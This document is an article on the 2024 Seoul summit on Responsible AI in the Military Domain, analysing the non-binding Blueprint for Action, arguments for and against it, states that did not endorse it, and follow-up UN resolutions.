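# The 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA)

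## The Seoul summit and how it came about

On 9 and 10 September 2024, South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of international meetings on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Officials, officers, company representatives and academics from more than 90 countries met in two Seoul hotels. At the close, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a 20-paragraph text. Their endorsement expressed political support but created no legal duty. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), which is state-funded and does research for South Korea's defence ministry, took part in the preparations, and one of its researchers has since written about military AI on the Korean Peninsula.

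### What military AI covers

In a text reprinted by the trade publication Defense and Munitions, the US Defense Department describes AI as a machine's ability to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as spotting patterns, predicting events or recommending a course of action. Armed forces have many such tasks, and most do not involve firing weapons. At regional meetings before the summit, states discussed intelligence and surveillance, cyber operations, electronic warfare, training, simulation, planning and back-end support, according to *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024), a report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). A later UNIDIR survey (2025) also includes logistics, as well as command and control (directing forces).

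Public debate has concentrated on a narrower class, lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed these systems at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* points out that, until recently, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with these systems. The UN General Assembly called for an examination of the wider field only in late 2024, some months after the Seoul summit.

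The most consequential omission was probably decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions, such as striking a particular target, to a human who decides. For example, a program might search hours of drone footage and give an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike. The program is not an autonomous weapon, because the officer chooses. But if the officer has twenty seconds for each building and cannot check why it is on the list, the officer may have little real control over the decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), compared the two kinds of system and concluded that some lessons from the autonomous-weapons debate also apply to decision-support systems, notably on oversight, legal compliance and accountability. It also found that decision-support systems raise issues that the weapons talks have neglected or barely explored, and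 it advised states to consider whether these systems need a separate multilateral process.

### The Hague, 2023

In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling on its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first REAIM summit to that motion. The summit had a much broader subject than the motion, and its outcome was much softer than a treaty. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, businesses, universities, think tanks and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). South Korea had already run sessions on AI and international security at its own annual security forum, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Co-hosting the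 REAIM 2023 Summit* records.

The outcome was a non-binding, 25-point Call to Action. Its supporters undertake to "ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM Call to Action*, 2023). They stress human oversight but concede that people have limited time and capacity to exercise it. One point raises the concerns that a state may fall behind militarily if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI without enough testing. The text contains no prohibitions. It refers to international law in general but does not name international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and protects civilians. Most of the final points are invitations to write national strategies, fund research and share good practice.

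News reports from The Hague counted 60 endorsing states or slightly more, but the official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. The list includes China and the United States but not India, Israel or Kenya. Russia is also absent, although some accounts of the summit describe it as an endorser. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reports that Russia was not invited to either the first or the second summit, amid condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine. China gave its support but recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

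At the same meeting, the United States launched its own non-binding text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It is addressed to states and, unlike the Call to Action, refers expressly to international humanitarian law and to a responsible human chain of command. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China had not joined when Wang covered the announcement for the South China Morning Post that month. The Dutch also used the meeting to announce an expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), to work on definitions and on conditions for governing the technology. GC REAIM published its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), a year after the Seoul summit.

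### Preparing the second summit

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries ran the 2024 summit jointly. On 3 June, about a hundred days before the summit, the foreign ministry convened the bodies involved: the two ministries, the army, navy and air force, KIDA, the state-run Agency for Defense Development and the Personal Information Protection Commission (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The ministries had scheduled the summit for the same week as two other defence gatherings, a meeting of defence ministers from states in the UN Command in Korea and the Seoul Defense Dialogue, and the June meeting was partly meant to coordinate the three.

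At that point South Korea had two co-hosts, the Netherlands and Singapore. *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that the ministry named the same two on 1 August, when it briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the programme and the planned outcome. Kenya and the United Kingdom joined before the opening. Kenya had not endorsed the Call to Action, but it had hosted the African round of the regional consultations in June. The first round, in Singapore in February, drew representatives of 15 countries, according to *Dr Ng* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. Other rounds covered Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia, and Europe and North America. These meetings gave governments with little military AI of their own a chance to comment before a text reached ministers.

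### Two days in Seoul

More than 2,000 people registered, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), from the country's Ministry of National Defense, gives a figure of about 1,000 government officials from 90 countries, so officials made up roughly half of the attendees if most of those who registered came. Singapore's defence ministry, though, counted 96 countries at the opening session. The United States and China both attended. Of South Korea's four co-hosts, three sent their defence ministers and Britain sent a senior civil servant.

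In his opening speech, the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, set out three tasks, which were to assess how AI affects international security, to put responsible use into practice, and to settle how states should govern the technology. For the second, he named legal reviews, safeguards against misuse and mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight (Cho, 2024, *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). The three plenary sessions took up these tasks in the same order. Each began with a panel and then divided into breakout sessions. Sixty-two organisations contributed to the 47 breakout sessions, of which 13 followed the first panel and 21 the second, leaving 13 for the third.

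The first panel brought together the chief of staff of the South Korean air force, a deputy secretary from Singapore's defence ministry, the chief digital and AI officer of the American arms company Lockheed Martin, the head of a research centre at the University of Dubai, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In two further sessions, the "REAIM Talks", technical people spoke to policymakers. One covered what officials should understand about AI, and the other covered how engineers might build a policy into a system.

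The breakout sessions questioned some of the vocabulary of responsible AI. One, run by a project at the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, discussed explainability, meaning how far people can understand why a system produced a given output. The organisers asked whether law, ethics or military operations require explainability at all, although diplomats tend to treat it as an obvious good. They also asked how, if it is required, developers and armed forces could secure it from design through to use. *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (Asser Institute, 2024) stresses that personnel must be able to use an explanation under operational conditions. This is a harder test than technical soundness, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help a gun crew with seconds to act. The panel consisted of an engineering lecturer, a lawyer from the US Eighth Army in Korea,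 a philosopher and a researcher in international law.

SIPRI and the German foreign office held another session, on bias and international humanitarian law (SIPRI 2024). Bias here means a systematic error, for instance when a system's training data lead it to mistake men of a certain age or dress for fighters. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, so such an error is a legal problem as well as a technical one. SIPRI complained that the effect of bias on compliance had received little attention. A third session, which SIPRI ran with Switzerland, asked what people worried about AI in military decision-making, a subject the UN weapons talks had largely not addressed, could learn from the long debate on autonomous weapons. The room was full, and the Swiss state secretary for security policy attended.

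South Korean companies also demonstrated military AI in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) says that they used the event to promote their products to foreign visitors and to learn about responsible use. The Agency for Defense Development showed the two host ministers a robot that explores on its own. An organiser that sells military AI has an interest in rules that still allow sales, as do most states with an arms industry.

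The preparatory team planned a day of events at the second hotel for visitors aged 19 to 34. The programme, *2024 REAIM 고위급회의 청년 부대행사 기본계획* (2024 REAIM 고위급회의 준비기획단, 2024), includes a tabletop exercise, a game in which players discuss an invented scenario. Groups of five were to spend 25 minutes on an ethical dilemma in developing a military AI system and another 25 on a dilemma in using one in combat, followed by a general discussion.

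On the second day, Cho chaired a ministerial roundtable where representatives of more than 90 states gave their national views on priorities, risks and cooperation. The Blueprint was endorsed at the closing session, which followed immediately.

### A forum and a negotiation

Treaty negotiations, such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons, work quite differently. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night.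 "Protocol" became "instrument". Russia would not accept "negotiate", and by half past three in the morning it had been replaced with "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The final mandate was for an expert group to report in 2028, and it left open whether the outcome would be legally binding.

No state had that kind of veto in Seoul. A government that disliked the Blueprint could withhold its endorsement, as China did, and the others went ahead. The hosts also decided whom to invite, which allowed them to exclude Russia. Agreement is much quicker to reach this way, but it commits states to much less, because endorsement creates no legal duties between them and states that don't endorse take on no commitments. Some governments may prefer it for that reason. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats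 told Politico that South Korea was among the states resisting binding rules at the Geneva conference. This account is second-hand and comes from two years after the summit, but it fits a policy of favouring shared norms over new legal duties.

The foreign ministry's reports on the summit do not name the Blueprint's drafters. In his closing speech, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) presented the text as the combined wisdom of governments, academia, industry and civil society. The summit's panels are unlikely to have contributed much, because ministers endorsed the text on the second day and the ministry had been briefing embassies on the planned outcome since August. Outsiders could contribute earlier, through the regional consultations and expert papers such as *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), which the two UNIDIR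 researchers wrote to support the preparations. UNIDIR (2026) says that it has advised successive REAIM hosts, including South Korea. The UNIDIR programme behind that paper is partly funded by Microsoft and the governments of South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, so some of the outside advice came from researchers whose programme the hosts were already funding.

Endorsing the Blueprint was left to governments, and the official tally counts only states. The earlier Call to Action had ended by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide", including companies and universities, to join it.

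## The Blueprint for Action: the case for it and the case against

The Blueprint gives companies and universities a smaller place than the Call to Action did. At the end of REAIM (2024), the endorsing states invite other states to "join" the Blueprint, while everyone else may "support and associate with" it. In most other respects the Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action. After a short preamble, its 20 paragraphs cover the effects of AI on peace and security (1–6), the implementation of responsible AI (7–12) and future governance (13–20). All 20 depend grammatically on the words "we invite all stakeholders", so even the most firmly worded paragraphs are invitations.

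### Peace and security

The opening paragraphs describe both benefits and risks. AI might give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield and make attacks more precise, which could protect civilians. It might also help inspectors verify arms control agreements. But it might malfunction because of design flaws or biased data, contribute to an arms race, or lower the threshold for conflict.

Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint lists five uses of AI that could deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare, and information operations. It puts decision-support systems alongside weapons, which the UN weapons talks had never managed to do. But it does not rank the five uses or attach requirements to any of them, so it treats a program that recommends targets the same as one that writes propaganda.

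The passage on nuclear weapons, in paragraph 5, is more exact. It calls human control and involvement crucial for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the passage well beyond the launch order. For example, a leader might order a launch because a program that sorts radar signals warned of incoming missiles, and on a plain reading humans should keep control at that step too. The rest of the paragraph concerns the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 6 calls for security measures to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", a term the Blueprint does not define.

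### Implementation

According to paragraph 7, states must develop and use military AI in line with international law, including international humanitarian law and human rights law. Paragraph 8 stresses the importance of national strategies, standards and, where appropriate, legislation. Paragraph 9 then sets out six principles, which the drafters describe as not exhaustive:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
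- Their use must comply with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer this to machines.
- Safeguards should reduce malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those from biased data.
- Human involvement should be "appropriate" at every stage from development to use, with measures to preserve human judgement and control when armed forces use force.
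- The people who work with a system should be able to understand and explain its output, trace how it came about, and trust it.

The word "trust" is a little odd in the last of these, because a common worry is that people trust such systems too readily. The Call to Action had asked for training on how far users should rely on AI.

Paragraph 10 comes closest to engineering practice. It lists testing and evaluation, formal accreditation, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training, cybersecurity, clear accountability, and checks that a system meets its specification and does its job. Paragraph 11 encourages legal reviews, in which a state's lawyers examine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. It also encourages confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reassure each other, such as exchanging information on their policies. Paragraph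 12 adds that none of this should hamper research, experimentation or innovation.

### Future governance

The last eight paragraphs are mainly about dialogue between states. States should build a common understanding of the technology, keep the discussion open to countries with different security concerns, and help developing countries acquire the expertise to take part. The Blueprint calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that keeps pace with the technology (paragraph 18). It also lists the other forums, including the UN weapons talks and the US-led Political Declaration, and describes them all as complementary (paragraph 19). A state could therefore endorse the Blueprint without giving up its position in any other forum.

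### What endorsing states promise

Five of the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs begin with "recognize", four with "stress", two each with "affirm" and "acknowledge", and one each with "underscore", "emphasize", "note" and "encourage". A government can recognise or stress something without changing what its armed forces do.

That leaves three paragraphs that begin with "commit". In paragraph 10, states commit to discussing the development of measures such as testing, but not to carrying out tests. In paragraph 16 they commit to more cooperation on capacity-building, and in paragraph 20 to continued dialogue. A government could keep all three commitments by attending the later meetings and helping to pay for a training course, without ever testing a system. Some paragraphs contain stronger wording, notably "must" in paragraph 7, but it restates law that binds states whether or not they endorse the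 Blueprint.

The Blueprint still adds a good deal to what the Call to Action covered. The earlier text contains nothing on nuclear weapons, legal reviews or confidence-building, and does not name international humanitarian law or decision-support systems. On two points, though, the Blueprint is weaker. In the Call to Action, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, states affirmed that safeguards for data protection and data quality should exist from the early design phase. In paragraph 17 of the Blueprint, they only acknowledge a need for "further discussions" on the subject. The Blueprint also omits the earlier reminder that people who oversee AI have limited time and capacity.

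### Twenty seconds per building

That reminder matters for the officer with the ranked list of buildings. Suppose the officer is now a commander who must approve each strike. The list has 60 buildings, and at 20 seconds each the commander finishes it in 20 minutes. This is plausible because Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* describes military AI that already proposes or executes strikes in seconds with limited human oversight.

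The program is a possible high-impact use under paragraph 4 of the Blueprint. Paragraph 7 requires each attack to comply with humanitarian law, so the commander has to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and take precautions. The commander, not the program, is accountable for the result. Paragraph 11 encourages a legal review, and paragraph 10 promises dialogue on how to test such a program. Under paragraph 9, the army should guard against errors from biased data, and the commander should be able to trace why a building is on the list.

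The Blueprint neither defines "appropriate" human involvement nor names anyone to judge it, so it doesn't settle whether 20 seconds is enough. One government could argue that the commander's approval is appropriate because the army tested the program and trained the commander. Another could reply that nobody can check a building in 20 seconds, so the approval is a formality. Both could endorse the Blueprint, and the commander might then have to answer for an error that there was no time to detect.

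There is a reasonable case for the vague word, because the human involvement needed depends on the context. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds to approve an interception, and the missile carries no civilians. A fixed minimum approval time suited to attacks on buildings would make no sense there. GC REAIM likewise holds that questions about human agency "cannot be answered in the abstract". But a standard that depends on context is of little use until somebody works through the contexts, and several governments have asked for this. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports on five regional consultations held in 2025. Some participants wanted to know which forms of human involvement are acceptable for which application, and whether "pressing a button" counts as involvement at all.

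The same meetings included a tabletop exercise, which produced more practical answers. Participants wanted the commander's screen to show estimated collateral damage and the presence of civilians. If the program displayed a "success rate", they wanted success clearly defined and the data behind the figure explained. Such requirements would help determine whether 20 seconds is enough, but the Blueprint has none. The outcome text of the 2026 REAIM summit comes closer, since it lists training and fatigue among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate.

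### The case for a flexible text

South Korea made the fullest case for this approach in 2025, in its written views to the UN on military AI. It argued that governance has to be able to adapt because the technology changes quickly, and that binding rules are "premature" because states lack a shared understanding of responsible use. It also warned that an excessive focus on risk could stifle innovation and obscure uses that serve peace, such as monitoring ceasefires. It recommended moving in small steps, through continued dialogue.

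Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, told the summit that countries need a common framework because every country will want to use AI to gain an edge over its adversaries. Singapore's Ministry of Defence quotes Ng as saying the Blueprint gives armed forces "action-oriented guidelines".

The Netherlands wanted broad participation from the start. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) hoped that more states would join the Call to Action and urged those present to persuade them. Two years later, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, David van Weel and Ruben Brekelmans, gave a reason for involving more states in their foreword to the GC REAIM report. A military AI system can fail because its training data do not match conditions on the ground or because an enemy manipulates it. Every armed force that uses AI faces these problems and has an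 interest in reliable systems, so the ministers wanted states from every region to work on the problems together with industry.

In the commentary *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, the South Korean academic Song says that developing countries can help write norms only if others first help them build expertise. Song also reads the Blueprint as requiring a discussion that excludes no one, which is hard to reconcile with the hosts' decision not to invite Russia.

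The Blueprint attracts many states partly because it requires so little of them, which weakens the supporters' case. Ng said that Singapore endorsed it because it was already "aligned to our national and defence sector blueprint", so Singapore apparently did not have to change anything at home. South Korea's submission to the UN repeats the six principles and the passage on nuclear weapons almost word for word. But where it follows paragraph 11, it keeps confidence-building and leaves out legal reviews. The omission may be accidental, since South Korea's foreign minister had named legal reviews in his opening speech in Seoul. Because the Blueprint is non-binding, though, states are free to keep only the items they like.

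### Resources or law

Critics of the Blueprint want different remedies. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, accepts that there may never be a treaty and that agreed norms could restrain states in the meantime. In *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game*, which RSIS published in January 2025, Harjani praises the passages on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data, but objects that the Blueprint gives no guidance on implementation and provides no institution through which states could fund it.

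Encouraging legal reviews, for example, does little for a defence ministry that has nobody to conduct them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review new weapons, but Harjani points out that few countries have the capacity to do so and that the Protocol does not prescribe a method. AI makes the task harder because it is not a countable object like a missile, and the same software may serve many purposes.

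Harjani therefore proposed working groups on particular issues, each led by one of the five co-hosts. Endorsing states could pay to extend the mandate of GC REAIM, the expert commission, so it could support them. They could also make the regional consultations permanent and fund implementation region by region, which many governments might find easier to accept than paying into a global body.

Supporters of binding law think money would not be enough. Canton of Geneva's *AI in the use of force*, a call for regulation, argues that no international rules govern the AI systems that now find targets and increasingly automate attacks. This overstates the gap, because humanitarian law applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses, but no treaty deals specifically with these systems. When the Call to Action appeared, Courthouse News remarked that it fell short of the restrictions on other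 weapons, and the Blueprint does too. Afina reports that some participants in the 2025 consultations made a related complaint. Each state implements as much of a non-binding text as it chooses, and the Blueprint expects no more of states that can build advanced systems than of states that cannot.

A binding rule could forbid a use outright and give other states grounds to complain about violations. South Korea's reply is that states do not yet agree on what is responsible. That argument has some force for decision-support systems, where even the meaning of "human involvement" is in dispute. It has much less force for nuclear weapons, because the Blueprint already states a fairly clear position on them and, as Harjani notes, the leaders of China and the United States said in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear use.

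### What followed

The dialogue that endorsing states had promised took place. On 20 and 21 May 2025 South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands held the Asia-Pacific consultation in Seoul, with about 40 officials from the foreign and defence ministries of 12 countries. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025) says the meeting was held to share new national policies and prepare for the third summit. The vice foreign minister for strategy and intelligence, Cho Koo-rae, called for norms that reflect both the risks and the benefits of the technology. Further rounds followed in Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. These consultations partly provided the regular regional meetings that Harjani wanted, though fewer countries attended the Seoul round than the 15 that had met in Singapore the year before.

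GC REAIM published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commissioners use "responsibility by design" to mean that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from its conception to its retirement. Their three guiding principles are compliance with international law, structured design and testing that leave humans responsible for all critical decisions, and institutions that train people and equip them to make informed decisions. These principles resemble paragraphs 7 to 10 of the Blueprint, but the report assigns the work to specific stages and people. For the program that ranks buildings, developers would check data quality, commanders would learn how the program fails, and the program would be reviewed after use to decide whether to keep, modify or retire it.

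Two of the five core recommendations propose a permanent dialogue, which could grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting, and an expert network to spread knowledge. Two others ask states to translate law and ethics into detailed guidance, including on which uses are unlawful, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility and rest on rigorous testing. The remaining one calls for agreement "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise nuclear use stays under human control. Michael Horowitz, a GC REAIM commissioner at the University of Pennsylvania, has also stressed the need for such an agreement. The proposed rule is firmer than the Blueprint but narrower, because it covers only the decision to authorise use, not the actions that inform it. The explanation beneath the recommendation softens it by allowing national policy declarations in place of an international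 agreement.

The commission did not receive the larger role that Harjani had in mind. It ended its work when it published the report, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which served as its secretariat. South Korea did pay for a series of UN discussions in 2025, according to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, and it funded Afina's study together with Spain. These meetings and research help share knowledge, but they do not give any army a testing programme or a team of weapons lawyers.

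There is little evidence that the Blueprint changed national policy. In the 2025 consultations, states said that both REAIM texts had informed their strategies, and participants said that REAIM's discussions and outputs had informed Article 36 reviews. But these are the states' own accounts, and the passage on REAIM's effects names no country or document. Afina also reports that many African strategies on military AI appeared in 2024 and 2025, but participants credited them to the regional consultations of 2024, which came before the Blueprint. National policy may also have influenced support for the texts, because states that already had a policy found them easier to endorse, while several without one gave that as a reason for holding back.

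The co-hosts' own records offer little evidence of the Blueprint's influence. South Korea's submission to the UN lists a data policy division created in its defence ministry in 2022, a high-level committee on data and AI from 2024 and an AI policy team from 2025, but does not attribute any of them to the Blueprint. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses how well the ministry puts responsible AI into practice, and builds on a case the ministry made in 2022.

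Any effect of the Blueprint on what armies do would probably show up in procurement, because a buyer can refuse a system that does not meet its terms. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study partly funded by the Dutch defence ministry, count the Blueprint among the commitments that should shape purchases. They found it difficult to establish how states carry out such commitments while rushing to buy AI. In 2023 the United States set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In Ukraine, military units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace. These products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public.

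Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states turn their principles into published specifications that set acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols before they invite bids. An army buying the program that ranks buildings would then have to decide how often the program may be wrong before any commander used it.

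## The states that did not endorse, and what states did next

Endorsing the Blueprint commits a government to little, yet about a third of the governments represented in Seoul did not endorse it. The exact share is uncertain because attendance figures differ. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 61 endorsements two days after the summit and gave no new total when it summarised the event in 2025. The ministry put attendance at "over 90" countries, while Singapore counted 96. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article, also cites the ministry for a figure of 96 countries, with 1,952 participants. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024), an early Reuters dispatch, specifies that the 96 countries sent government representatives.

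If 96 states attended, at least 35 of them did not endorse the text, and the number is higher if any of the 61 endorsing states did not attend. The usual figure of about 30 comes from a later Reuters report by Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, which says "roughly 30 nations" sent a representative but did not back the text. That figure was probably reached by subtracting 61 from "over 90". Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) later omitted "roughly" and gave 96, 61 and 30 together, although the three figures are incompatible.

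According to the same commentary, India and Israel, like China, attended the summit but did not endorse its outcome document. The hosts did not invite Russia.

### China's silence

A Chinese delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, joined the ministerial discussion. The day after the summit, a Chinese broadcaster asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, for details. Mao listed the principles the delegation had presented, including a people-centred approach and multilateralism, and said other parties had recognised them, but did not mention the Blueprint (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Fox News (2024) noted that the spokesperson gave no reason for China's refusal to endorse it. The state-run Global Times also gave no reason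 in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), but complained that foreign media had "hyped" the matter.

China's case therefore has to be inferred from what its officials did say. Ma told the summit that all countries, especially major powers, should be prudent with military AI, respect each other's security concerns, and avoid misperception and an arms race. Ma also encouraged risk assessment and training. Little of this conflicts with the Blueprint. Mao, however, wanted states to reach consensus through dialogue and build "an open, just and effective mechanism on security governance". A summit whose hosts choose the guests and present a finished text to endorse or decline is arguably not such a mechanism. This is China's best available argument, though its officials did not make it against the Blueprint.

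Analysts have offered other explanations. Each has to account for the fact that China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023.

One possible reason China did not endorse the Blueprint is strategic freedom. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, observers suspect that China wants to bring AI into its armed forces as fast as possible, and is wary of frameworks that could slow it down while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. But China had the same rivalry and ambitions when it endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023, and the United States had imposed sweeping chip controls the previous October. The Blueprint is more specific than the Call to Action, which may have made China more cautious, but its three commitments are to dialogue and cooperation, so endorsing it would hardly have constrained a weapons programme.

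The foundation also points to China's preference for UN-led frameworks over agreements it sees as dominated by the West. That preference alone doesn't explain the change, since China recommended the UN in 2023 and still endorsed the Call to Action. But by the second summit, China had more of its own work to promote. It had launched its Global Initiative for AI Governance in October 2023, and in July 2024 the General Assembly had adopted its resolution on AI capacity-building. China therefore had less reason to endorse a text from another group.

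News coverage concentrated on nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an Agence France-Presse report, linked China's refusal to the nuclear language, and GZERO Media (2024) described the whole Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The earlier Call to Action did not mention nuclear weapons, which is consistent with this explanation. But the Blueprint is non-binding and only one of its paragraphs concerns nuclear weapons, so "ban" is inaccurate. Two months later, China's leader agreed with the US president that humans should decide on nuclear use, so China is unlikely to have objected to the principle. It may have disliked the Blueprint's wider wording, which also covers actions that inform the decision, or preferred to negotiate directly with the United States.

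China may also have declined to endorse the Blueprint because doing so could have looked like indirect approval of an American text. Dawn reported that South Korean officials acknowledged the Blueprint covers much of the same ground as the US-led Political Declaration, which China had not joined. The Blueprint also lists that declaration among complementary initiatives. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the timing, since the United States had launched the declaration only at the 2023 summit.

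Of these explanations, the preference for the UN agrees best with what China did afterwards.

### India, Israel and Russia

India and Israel had not endorsed the Call to Action, so they did not change position in Seoul. Neither appears to have published a reason for not endorsing there. The closest India has come is a November 2025 statement explaining its vote on a UN resolution about military AI (India, 2025). It voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs. India holds that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and says it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in armed conflict, including for AI.

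The Blueprint names human rights law among the rules that military AI must follow, so India would have had the same objection in Seoul. That objection alone might explain why India did not endorse the Blueprint. It is a weaker explanation for India's decision not to endorse the 2023 Call to Action, which refers to international law only in general terms.

Israel's reasons for not endorsing are even less clear. Like China and India, it abstained in the General Assembly's December 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. All three may be wary of texts that could lead to limits on weapons, and the Blueprint puts AI-enabled weapons first among the uses that deserve attention.

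Russia, which was not invited to the summit, set out its view at a UN meeting in June 2026, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. It said it did not oppose a multilateral dialogue if it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. It called the REAIM process "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. The complaint about exclusion has some merit, since the summits are presented as inclusive. But Russia also voted against both UN resolutions on military AI, where it had the same rights as every other member, so exclusion cannot be its only objection.

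### From Seoul to the General Assembly

South Korea intended from the start to take the subject to the UN. At the Seoul roundtable, Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, announced that Kenya would join the Netherlands and South Korea in a core group backing the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea submitted it that autumn with more than 60 co-sponsors. The General Assembly's First Committee, where states first vote on disarmament texts, approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

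The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions and 27 members not voting. North Korea and Russia opposed it. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, India and Israel, which had not endorsed the Seoul document three months earlier, voted in favour, as did the United States.

The text they voted for was much less substantial than the Blueprint. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI, encourages states to keep discussing the subject and calls on them to help developing countries voluntarily. Its most concrete provision asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them the following year, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. It does not mention nuclear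 weapons, legal reviews or the Blueprint. The preamble notes a need for safeguards, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but does not ask states to adopt specific ones. A government could vote for the resolution simply because it wanted the discussion to take place at the UN.

The Secretary-General published the report in 2025, the first on military AI by any holder of the office (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). A second resolution then proposed that states meet in Geneva to discuss the report and consider next steps. The First Committee approved this resolution on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.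 The opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

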